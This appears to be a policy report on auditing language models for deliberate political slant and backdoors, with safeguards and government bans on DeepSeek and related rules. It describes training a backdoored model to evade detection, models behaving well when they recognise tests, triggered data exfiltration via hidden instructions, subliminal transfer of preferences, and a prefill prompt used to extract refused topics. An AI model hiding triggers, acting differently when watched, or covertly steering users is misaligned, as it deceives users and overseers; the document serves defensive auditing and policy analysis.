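They instead compare the suspect model with one they assume is clean. They train the clean model to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on 518 groups of prompts about different subjects and see where their activations still differ. Prompts related to the trigger tend to stand out, so an auditor can look for clues in the groups with the largest differences.

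In eight models with backdoors, prompts containing the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Real censorship was much harder to detect, with questions on sensitive Chinese politics scoring about 5 standard deviations for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.9 or 1.8 for a small DeepSeek model, depending on the measure. The cut-off for the top 5% was 1.6. A method that works well on planted backdoors can therefore work poorly on behaviour that companies have put into their products.

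The researchers also tried to hide one backdoor by training the model to resemble the clean one. At the strongest setting, the group of prompts that revealed the backdoor fell from first to 86th out of 518, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. They see this as encouraging for defenders. A 13% success rate may be too low for a backdoor that unlocks dangerous instructions, but it might be enough for a provider that wanted to slant thousands of policy summaries.

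The comparison also requires a clean model, and the council may not have one. Even if the provider publishes a version from before post-training, that version could contain the same backdoor. The council could use another company's model instead, but honest companies train their models to handle sensitive questions differently, so some differences would be innocent. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which tested whether auditors could detect models that deliberately underperform, notes that comparing internal features would have been much harder without the original model.

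Other attempts to recover triggers have been less successful. Qin, Hua and colleagues reliably found the trigger in simple test models, but none of their methods worked in realistic ones. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that the search is hopeless unless the defender knows what the attacker wants, because any model contains countless harmless behaviours that look like backdoors, such as reliably changing its output when told to respond in Spanish. Haselhorst and colleagues' results suggest this is too pessimistic, since their method had no information about the attacker's aim. However, a person must still decide which of the unusual subjects it lists are sinister.

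### What a clean result proves

Suppose the council runs n independent tests and finds no slanted answers. If the true rate of slanted answers is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 30 in every million answers.

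The same reasoning applies to tests of the detectors. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. (The 3/n shortcut gives 23%, because it is less accurate for small n.)

The bound also holds only if the judge detects every slanted answer. If the judge detects only 45% of them, the upper bound after 100,000 tests with none detected rises to nearly 7 in 100,000.

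A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts like those tested. Suppose a backdoor is triggered by the name of one ministry, which appears in one ordinary prompt in a million. A random sample of 100,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including that name. Inside the ministry, the name might appear in half of all prompts. The council should therefore test with its own documents, letterheads and job titles. It should also repeat each test, because a trigger may not work every time. If a trigger works on 8% of attempts, a rate consistent with Hu and colleagues' experiment, the council needs 36 attempts with the right trigger for a 95% chance of seeing its effect.

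Models may also recognise that they are being tested, and a model trained to steer could behave well whenever it does.

Testing also has theoretical limits. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two main results about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The first applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. An attacker can build a backdoored version of any classifier such that no tester with realistic computing power can find an input on which the two versions disagree. The backdoored version checks each input for a hidden digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. The proof assumes, as most internet security does, that nobody can forge such signatures. Someone who could inspect the weights might still find the part that checks signatures.

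In the second result, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but this requires much more specific conditions. The result covers certain simple models whose training begins with a large set of random numbers, and the attacker hides the backdoor in the choice of those numbers. It also assumes that a particular mathematical problem, related to those used in post-quantum cryptography, is too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

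Neither proof covers a large language model trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, provided the attacker can hide a signal in text without changing its apparent meaning. Nobody appears to have put such a backdoor into a commercial assistant.

If their assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. They are less relevant to steering the public. A resident asking about parking permits would never type a secret signature by accident, so an attacker would have to get it into the conversation some other way, perhaps in an email that the assistant reads. To influence ordinary users, a provider needs a trigger that occurs naturally in what they write, which testers have at least some chance of finding.

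### Telling deliberate steering from inherited slant

Even a perfect test of an assistant's answers wouldn't show why they are slanted. Comparing models' activations can't show this either, as Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge, because a deliberately planted behaviour and an accidental effect of post-training can look alike.

Even many examples of ordinary state-aligned framing don't make a strong case that a provider deliberately steers foreigners, because such framing is also likely from a provider that merely follows Chinese rules. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an investigator starts with a 1% estimate that a provider is steering foreigners deliberately. She finds that its model repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan, which she would expect 90% of the time from a provider that steers foreigners and 60% of the time from one that only follows the rules. Her estimate should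 rise only to about 1.5%. If she instead finds something she would expect 50% of the time with deliberate steering and 1% of the time without it, her estimate should rise to about 34%.

Internal documents would be the best evidence, particularly if they described both the intended effect and the intended audience. An instruction to give the Chinese government's position on Taiwan wouldn't be enough, because a Chinese company needs such instructions to register its service at home. An instruction to give European officials more favourable answers about port security would be very hard to explain innocently. Testimony from employees would also help, as would training examples written to steer users, if investigators could confirm that the provider had used them.

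A sudden change in answers can also be a sign of steering. Grok's remarks about South Africa began abruptly and appeared in answers to unrelated questions, which pointed to a change in its instructions before xAI confirmed one. But many answers also change at once for ordinary reasons when a provider releases a new model. An overnight shift in answers on one foreign dispute would be more suspicious if the model's style, coding ability and answers on other subjects stayed the same. Even then, the provider might have been reacting to a new rule in its own country, so investigators would need to check whether users there saw the same change.

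If a hosted service gives two accounts different answers to an identically worded question, and nothing about the accounts reaches the model, the host must be treating them differently. Training data can't explain that difference, though it can easily make a model answer differently in Chinese and English. The reason may still be innocent, because companies often test new versions on randomly chosen users. Investigators would therefore need many accounts to see whether the answers differ by something politically meaningful, such as whether the user works for a defence ministry.

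A very precise trigger in downloaded weights would be suspicious. Lamerton and Roger found that their model's hidden loyalty spread to unintended conversations unless they trained it on counterexamples. If a model favoured one politician but behaved normally in nearly identical conversations about others, someone may have trained it on counterexamples to keep the behaviour narrow. That would be good evidence that the behaviour was designed, but it wouldn't show who designed it. Anyone can retrain open weights and upload the result, so investigators would have to check whether the provider's original release behaved the same way.

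Testers can also rule out ignorance as an innocent explanation for a model's evasions by drawing out the facts it withholds. If a model usually evades questions about Tiananmen but lists the facts when a tester changes the question's format, post-training probably taught it to evade. But a company might train a model this way solely to satisfy its domestic regulator, so the result isn't evidence of an attempt to influence foreigners.

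Proving that a provider acted deliberately wouldn't prove that its government was involved. xAI said that one employee changed Grok's prompt without permission. An employee of a Chinese company could do the same. To blame a state, investigators would need evidence linking it to the decision, such as an order, a payment or messages between officials and company staff.

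## What self-hosting, retraining and cross-checking can prevent

The council can protect itself without finding out whether anyone intended harm. It needs to guard against slanted answers, behaviour that appears only when triggered, and the loss of tenants' data. Most safeguards help a lot with one of these risks and barely affect the others.

### Running a fixed copy offline

Suppose the council downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own server. Council staff compute a fingerprint of the model file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and then block the server's internet access. The provider can no longer rewrite hidden instructions, single out an officer's account or store her conversations.

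Self-hosting also removes the provider's filters. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will assist information operations, includes factually grounded claims critical of the Chinese government. Moonshot's service blocked 55 of 200 prompts about these claims. The filter that blocked them was outside the model, so a downloaded copy of Kimi wouldn't have it.

Self-hosting doesn't remove any slant in the weights, and tests of somebody else's copy are a poor guide to it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed clearly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but those from a copy on Amazon's cloud didn't. Naseh and colleagues found R1's censorship in the released weights, so Amazon may have been running a different version or adding something of its own.

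Triggers in the weights remain too, including any that depend on the date.

The council can easily block every connection if the assistant only summarises letters. If it also emails tenants, it needs an outside connection, and a trigger or a hijacker's hidden instruction could make it send data through it. The council can put a separate program between the assistant and that connection to allow only approved recipients and record every message. The assistant could still send one tenant's medical details to another, so the council should also limit it to one tenant's file at a time.

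### Retraining and editing the weights

The best-known attempt to remove Chinese censorship from a model is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American search company Perplexity retrained. The company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts about them, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers came from. In *R1 1776*, Perplexity describes a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages, and reports that the model's mathematics and reasoning scores stayed level with the original's.

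A fixed test finds only the censorship its designers thought of. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for forbidden topics. It prefills the model's reply with openings such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes" to make the model name some. It then has the model write six requests about each topic and submits them to the model. If the model refuses at least half the time, the program records the topic as forbidden and uses it to look for more.

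The researchers ran this search on a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. A compressed copy, which stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics that the uncompressed copy did not refuse. Perplexity had evaluated the uncompressed copy, but one of its engineers confirmed that its live service was running the compressed one. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

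Rounding is a likely explanation. With 8 bits, each weight can take only 256 values, so compression may undo a small change made by retraining. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) describes a newer case in which 4-bit storage rounded away most of an edit to one group of a model's weights. The council therefore has to test the compressed file it will run.

Ko's main experiment tested "uncensored" models, which volunteers make by editing a model's weights instead of retraining it. The volunteers find the pattern of internal activity that leads to refusals, then change the weights so that the model mostly can't produce it. The original Qwen3.8-Flash-Next refused to answer 23 of the 27 times it was asked about the 1989 protests, and the edited version never refused. But the edited version still answered yes 80% of the time when asked in English whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic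 of China, and 98% of the time when asked in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

Ko also tested the models on 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan, 14 of them taken unchanged from another researcher's study. The score below is the average probability that a model agrees with the Taiwanese statement minus the probability that it agrees with Beijing's. It runs from −1 (always Beijing's side) to +1 (always Taiwan's).

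| Model | Traditional characters | Simplified characters | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited to stop refusals | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Edited Qwen with four sentences of instructions | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |
| NVIDIA's Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |

The edit reduced the slant, but much less thoroughly than it removed refusals. That could leave the council worse off, because residents are less likely to notice a slanted answer than a refusal. The October results are a useful correction to Ko's February suggestion of "unlocked" models as one possible precaution.

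These scores depend heavily on wording. The edited Qwen's agreement in English that Taiwan belongs to the People's Republic fell from 80% to 9% when the statement called it "the Republic of China (Taiwan)". Ko also tested heavily compressed copies, which may behave differently from full-size ones.

There is less evidence about how much these changes reduce a model's general ability. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that both retraining and targeted weight edits reduced R1's political refusals while largely preserving its benchmark scores. Ko didn't measure the edited models' general ability, so it's unclear how well this holds for newer models.

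Retraining also may not remove a hidden trigger, because backdoors can survive safety training. And if the council downloads a version edited by a stranger, it has to trust the stranger as well as the provider. Ko compared the edited Qwen with the original and found changes in 144 of the 1,223 blocks of weights in one file, exactly the blocks its editor had declared. But a version with a backdoor planted using only those blocks would have passed the same check.

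### What derived models inherit

A company that builds on downloaded weights starts with any slant or backdoor they contain. It can instead use distillation, training a different model on the foreign model's answers, but censorship can survive this step. Rager and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 refused topics the original Llama model would discuss, such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system.

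Distillation can also pass on preferences that nobody would notice by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard anything that isn't a number and train a "student" model on the rest. The student is then more likely to answer "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

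Cloud and colleagues propose that training on the teacher's output pushes the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved. This should reproduce the teacher's preference only if both models started with the same weights, and the researchers' attempts with unrelated models failed.

Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on number lists. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, 19% did, and the median gain was only 0.8 points.

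The preference spread between models more easily when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, it spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from two generations of Qwen. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that ordinary answers can also pass a preference between different models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects.

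Subliminal learning can be fragile, though. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model with its standard system prompt, and in the best case it mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals. Without that prompt, the figure was 13%, close to the original model's 9%. The effect also disappeared when they retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues produced it with full retraining.

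If the council's contractor has one copy of Qwen write examples for training another, deleting every example that mentions politics might not keep a political preference from passing to the second copy. It is still unknown whether a political preference would spread this way, because the models in these experiments mostly passed on a fondness for an animal.

A model from an American company can still be subject to foreign influence in its training. NVIDIA says it used data generated with the Chinese models Qwen, Kimi and GLM in Bolt's post-training. When asked in simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, Bolt said yes with 91% probability, compared with 6% in traditional characters. Ko doesn't claim that the Chinese models caused this difference, and ordinary web text is another plausible cause. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those about Taiwan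 used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones.

### Asking a second model

If a council officer checked Qwen's answer about Taiwan against Bolt's in simplified characters, the two would probably agree, and she might take that as confirmation. A second model helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the first model's. Suppose each model leaves out an important fact in a share p of its answers, and the correlation between their omissions is ρ. The share of answers in which both leave it out is

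p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model omits a fact 10% of the time, both omit it 1% of the time if their omissions are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always omit it together. A French or American model may have learned from much of the same web text as a Chinese one, so the council should use its own questions to measure how often the models omit the same facts.

Asking one model the same question in two languages is an easier check. It would have exposed Bolt's contradiction but missed the edited Qwen's slant, because that model agreed with Beijing's statement in all three versions.

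Comparing answers from two unrelated models is a more promising way to detect backdoors activated by triggers, because the models are unlikely to contain the same one. If one model suddenly omits the weaknesses from a bidder's record, the other probably won't. Someone still has to decide which answer is right. The second model should also run on the council's own machines, so that tenants' letters aren't sent to another company.

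### Chosen sources, code scanners and human readers

The council can give the assistant approved documents and tell it to answer from them. The closest evidence that this works comes from Ko, who told the edited Qwen in four sentences that Taiwan is a sovereign state outside Beijing's jurisdiction and that the model could explain Beijing's claims but not present them as fact. These instructions brought the model close to a perfect score. They also raised its scores on the 1989 protests, which the instructions didn't mention.

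This test was easy because the instructions contained most of the answers. Ko notes that instructions asserting the opposite would presumably work too. The council's own web pages should cover nearly every question about bins and parking. They would help less with a 60-page bid, where the assistant has to decide what to leave out.

If council staff use the assistant to write software, a code scanner can check that software for known kinds of security flaw, whether they came from carelessness or a trigger. Scanners are worse at finding mistakes about who should see what, such as those in Hirundo's test, where apps exposed users' secrets to one another. Code with this kind of mistake can look normal, so a tester has to log in as one user and try to open another's records.

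Human review works best on actions. An officer who approves each outgoing email can spot a strange address. She is much less likely to notice that a fair-sounding summary omits a late delivery unless she reads the original bid, in which case the summary saves her no time. The council could check a random sample of summaries against the original bids and, for its largest contracts, read the bids in full.

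| Safeguard | Slanted answers | Triggered behaviour | Data loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed copy with no outside connections | Removes the provider's filters and hidden instructions, but not slant in the weights | Stops targeting by account, but not triggers in the weights | Strong protection until the assistant gets email or web access |
| Retraining or editing | Removes most refusals but less of the slant | Unreliable | No help |
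| Second model | Helps if the models make different mistakes | Helps if the models are unrelated | Adds risk if another company hosts it |
| Chosen sources | Help on subjects they cover | Little help | No help |
| Code scanner | No help | Catches familiar flaws in code | Catches some code that leaks data |
| Human review | Helps if the reader checks the original | Catches odd actions | Catches messages to the wrong person |

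### The price of these precautions, and the domestic alternative

Self-hosting a modest assistant can be cheap. Ko ran compressed copies of both models on a single graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The full-size R1, however, has 671 billion weights, which take up about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the council would need 42 such cards just to hold them.

Maintaining a retrained model is a continuing expense, because each new version of the foreign model would need retraining and testing again. Microsoft retrained its own version of R1 on 110,000 general examples and 350,000 safety examples in many languages, according to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1*. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* still warns that the model may have inherited limitations from the original. No company has offered Microsoft's version through OpenRouter since 12 December 2025, so a council that depended on it there would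 have had to host it or switch.

A domestic or allied model avoids some of this work, but its provider can still slant answers, as someone at xAI did with Grok, or build on foreign weights, as Cursor did. A model from an allied country does not necessarily give better answers either. The French model scored low on Ko's earlier Taiwan questions. The main advantage of a domestic provider is that the council can enforce a contract against it in a local court. The contract could require the provider to disclose which models it built on and which ones generated its training data.

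A self-hosted Qwen that answers from the council's own pages seems good enough for questions about bins and parking. A ministry negotiating over a port has much more to lose, and choosing the cheapest model would save it little by comparison. It would do better to pay for a domestic or allied model, run it on its own machines, and check the summaries with an unrelated model.

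## Government bans and purchasing rules

Since July 2026, American civilian agencies have been under orders to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' tools built on those products, from their systems. Most other bans cover only DeepSeek's app or online service. Governments have justified nearly all of these bans by citing the risk to their data. They address slanted answers mainly in rules about what agencies may buy.

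### How the American supply-chain act works

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 created a procedure for shutting a risky technology supplier out of federal systems. It starts with a referral to the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of officials from several agencies. The referral can come from inside or outside the government, according to Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington. The council reviews public and non-public information about the supplier and can recommend exclusion (no new purchases), removal (taking existing products out of service) or both. The supplier has 30 days to argue against the recommendation.

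The recommendation has no force until one of three officials issues an order based on it. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. A supplier can challenge an order only in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The court reviews whether the official acted lawfully and reasonably, so it is unlikely to assess the risk itself.

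Contractors must then look for the banned products in what they sell to the government and what they use to do the work. They must check a federal website for new orders at least every three months and make a "reasonable inquiry" if one might affect them, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). A contractor that finds a banned product has three business days to report it and another ten to explain how it is dealing with the problem.

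Federal purchasing rules define a reasonable inquiry as a search of information the company already has, with no need for an audit. Such a search can find a branded product that appears on an invoice, but it is less likely to find an AI model, because a company can build on one without telling its customers. Cursor launched Composer 2 without disclosing that it was built on a Moonshot model, so a contractor could have searched all its records for Moonshot's name and found nothing.

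The first public order was against Acronis, a Swiss backup software company. It took effect on 11 July 2025, but the government didn't publish it until 18 September. The Director of National Intelligence issued it, so it covered only intelligence agencies and systems that handle some kinds of classified information. It still affected agencies outside the Director's control, because the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, then removed Acronis from its online store and told its suppliers to check their own catalogues.

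### The DeepSeek order

Homeland Security's Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 against DeepSeek is dated 24 July 2026, but the department published it 88 days later, on 20 October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, including through approved product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove DeepSeek's products, and third-party products built on them, or request an exception. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the order exempts national security systems and systems for the most closely guarded intelligence.

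An agency has 60 days from "the issuance of this order" to request an exception in writing. It must give a compelling reason, such as harm to a critical part of its mission, and describe any other protections it could use. Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency approves or rejects each request. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order. Agencies presumably received the order directly, but a contractor that first read about it in October might have been too late to ask its agency to apply.

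Until removal is complete, the department encourages agencies to monitor network traffic, log what leaves their systems and flag unusual activity. These measures could catch an app sending data to China, but they wouldn't reveal that a summary it wrote was slanted.

The department's list of risks is almost entirely about data and software security. The department notes that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence agencies broad access to companies' infrastructure. It warns that DeepSeek collects personal details and may track users' devices, and that officials' prompts could produce "actionable intelligence". It also says the iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities and the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The list Bot Mutiny describes doesn't include influence on officials' beliefs, although CAISI, another part of the same government,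 had already measured Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers.

Basing the order on data risks is reasonable, because the evidence for them is much firmer than the evidence for covert steering. DeepSeek stored users' prompts in China, according to its own privacy policy, but nobody has shown that its answers changed an official's decision. However, the choice of grounds also affects how broadly the order can sensibly apply.

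### Which products count as built on DeepSeek

The order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which could mean very different things. A tool that sends text to DeepSeek's own service clearly qualifies. A copy of R1 on an American company's cloud probably does too, as do retrained versions such as Perplexity's R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1. The Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers is harder to classify because Meta made the original weights. A very broad reading might even include ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help.

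Most of the department's reasons apply only to the first of these products, because a copy of R1 on an American server sends nothing to DeepSeek. The case for banning such a copy depends on the department's least specific reason, that the models themselves may be unsafe. Researchers have found little to support that warning beyond CrowdStrike's disputed results on insecure code. Political slant, which the department doesn't mention, would be a better reason, since R1's censorship is in its weights.

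Enforcement will also be difficult. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party implementations are a major tracking problem. An agency can quickly block DeepSeek's website, but it can't see which model a vendor's document-search tool uses. It has to rely on the vendor to disclose this, and the vendor may have bought the tool from another company.

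### Apps, services and weights

Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 restricting DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The annual defence act passed that month also required the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its backer, the investment firm High-Flyer, and barred contractors from using such AI in their Pentagon work.

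American states acted earlier, but mostly against the app. In early 2025, Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from government devices, and New York and Virginia also banned it from state networks. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Taiwan told government agencies and critical infrastructure operators not to use the service, and Australia ordered DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off federal government systems. Italy's order protects the public's data rather than restricting what officials may use.

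The Czech Republic has distinguished most clearly between an AI provider's service and its model weights. Its cybersecurity agency warned in July 2025 against DeepSeek's apps, websites and API, and the government banned them from public administration. The warning does not cover open models that an organisation runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

| Rule | App and website | Service called over the internet | Downloaded weights |
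|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies, 2026 | Banned | Banned | Probably banned, including in other companies' products |
| US defence department, 2025 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Texas, New York and Virginia, 2025 | Banned on state devices | Blocked on state networks in New York and Virginia | Not the target |
| South Korean ministries, 2025 | Blocked on office computers | Blocked on office computers | Not the target |
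| Taiwan, 2025 | Banned | Banned | Unclear |
| Australia, 2025 | Banned | Banned | Unclear, since "products" could include them |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Banned | Banned | Allowed if run locally without contact with DeepSeek |

The Czech approach is a logical response to a concern about data. A government worried about slant or hidden triggers would also have to restrict the weights, as the American rules probably do.

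Several American proposals would go further. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood announced in February 2025 would ban DeepSeek from federal devices. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) noted that regulators could extend such a ban to all federal contractors. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require the supply-chain council to keep a public list of AI from adversary countries and generally bar agencies from using anything on it.

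None of these rules stops an ordinary American company from using a Chinese model. According to Cooper (2026) in Engadget, CNBC reported in July 2026 that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese models. Officials have also discussed a milder step, requiring companies to disclose that they use them.

### Objections from China, and from critics of the ban

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said Beijing opposes "overstretching" national security and politicising trade and technology, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory, said it ignored an understanding between the two countries' presidents, and promised "all necessary measures" against actions that cause substantive harm. Beijing's complaint is weakened by a warning about backdoors in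 Claude Code, published three months earlier in a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry.

A more practical objection comes from Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, who told the state newspaper Global Times that the ban would substantially raise costs for agencies and their contractors (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*). Price does seem to matter to American businesses. Zhang cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models have handled more than 30% of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter every week since February 2026, and as much as 46%. But OpenRouter's customers aren't typical, and Ma didn't estimate how much more the government would spend. An agency that wants to run a cheap model on its own machines can choose an American one, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

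Ma also argued that the order can't stop DeepSeek from spreading, because anyone can download the weights. That is true, but it is a weak objection to a rule about federal systems, because an agency can protect its own documents whatever everyone else downloads. The order may still affect private companies, because a software firm that sells to both government and business has a reason not to maintain two versions. Experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expect software firms and cloud providers to consider the order when they choose models. Supporters would probably welcome that, but it makes the order a trade measure as well as a security measure.

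Supporters reply that the danger to data outweighs all of this. Gottheimer called DeepSeek "a five-alarm national security fire" and claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data. The public evidence shows that DeepSeek stored data in China and secured it badly, but not that the party took it. Even without proof of theft, a government has reason to stop its officials from sending prompts to a company that a rival state can compel to hand them over.

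The order's narrowness is a more serious weakness. An agency could replace DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi and still comply, although Alibaba is subject to the same intelligence law and the slant in its small models has grown over successive generations. A switch to Qwen is plausible, because the House Homeland Security Committee found an Alibaba model on a US government website.

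The 2018 act protects suppliers from a ban based only on nationality, because the council has to assemble evidence against each company and a court can review the result. But this procedure may be too slow for AI, since a new company can release a popular model in the months it takes to exclude an old one.

### The same argument against an American company

The Pentagon has used the argument about provider control against Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco. The dispute began over what the military could do with Claude, not over slanted answers. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

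Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk?* identifies two laws that allow a supply chain risk designation, and the Pentagon used both. One is the 2018 act, and the other applies only to the defence department. JD Supra's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* noted early in the dispute that no council recommendation or formal exclusion order against Anthropic was public. But another part of the 2018 act lets the head of a single agency exclude a supplier from sensitive purchases without going through the council.

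In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that the designation under the defence law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

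The majority had a point technically, but every provider can influence its models, including any American company that replaces Anthropic. If control alone makes a supplier a risk, the government needs another reason to choose between suppliers. In DeepSeek's case, a rival state can compel the company. In Anthropic's case, the reason seems to have been that the company and the Pentagon publicly disagreed about how to use the product, which is poor evidence that Anthropic planned to tamper with it secretly.

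The appeals ruling rests on a broad reading of the 2018 act and may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. This matters to foreign customers too, because a provider that has seen a rival lose Pentagon business over a refusal has a reason to go along with informal requests, even though American surveillance law doesn't let Washington dictate a model's answers. There is no public evidence that Washington has asked any provider to alter what it tells foreigners.

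### European efforts to depend less on American providers

European governments have mostly worried about American access to data. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked a Microsoft executive to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval. He said he couldn't, but added that such a transfer had never happened.

To earn France's SecNumCloud certificate, a cloud company must limit non-European ownership and protect its customers' data from foreign law. The European Commission took a looser approach in October 2025, when it began scoring bidders for a €180 million cloud contract on how independent they are of foreign control. A Brazilian ministry could copy either method.

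These rules affect who hosts the technology more than which technology is used. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software in France and obtained the SecNumCloud certificate in December 2025. An American court would find it much harder to get a French agency's documents from S3NS than from Google. But if the agency ran an American model on S3NS's cloud, the model's answers would still have any slant that its provider had trained into it.

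### From a ban on foreign models to a right to test

The GSA first proposed banning foreign AI from its contracts, then settled on a rule closer to a testing requirement. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that an early draft of the contract clause allowed only "American AI Systems" and prohibited any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled. That would have excluded France's Mistral as well as DeepSeek and Qwen, and might also have excluded many small open-source components that almost all AI software uses.

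A revised draft replaced the ban with a duty to use, as far as possible, models that American companies develop and run free of foreign control, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. The June draft also required that no foreign government have the power to compel disclosure of the agency's data, and that no company under an adversary government's control develop or operate the core model (Holland & Knight, 2026). These conditions are better aimed than the original ban because they address who can put pressure on a supplier, not only where it is based.

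The final clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, the day before the DeepSeek order was published. It covers answers in much more detail than that order does, as Will (2026) describes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Vendors must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time. If a change materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful, the vendor must report it within seven days.

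Central testing makes financial sense because detecting a small slant takes thousands of answers, which is a burden for one council but trivial for a national government that can share the results. However, the clause relies on automated tests, and AI judges miss many slanted answers. A central team would also be unlikely to find a trigger tied to one ministry's letterhead unless that ministry supplied its own documents for testing.

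The seven-day rule depends on honest reporting, and a provider that was secretly steering users wouldn't report itself. The rule is more useful when the vendor is a separate company that notices a change in the provider's model. If the vendor knew and didn't report it, the government could cite a clear breach of contract.

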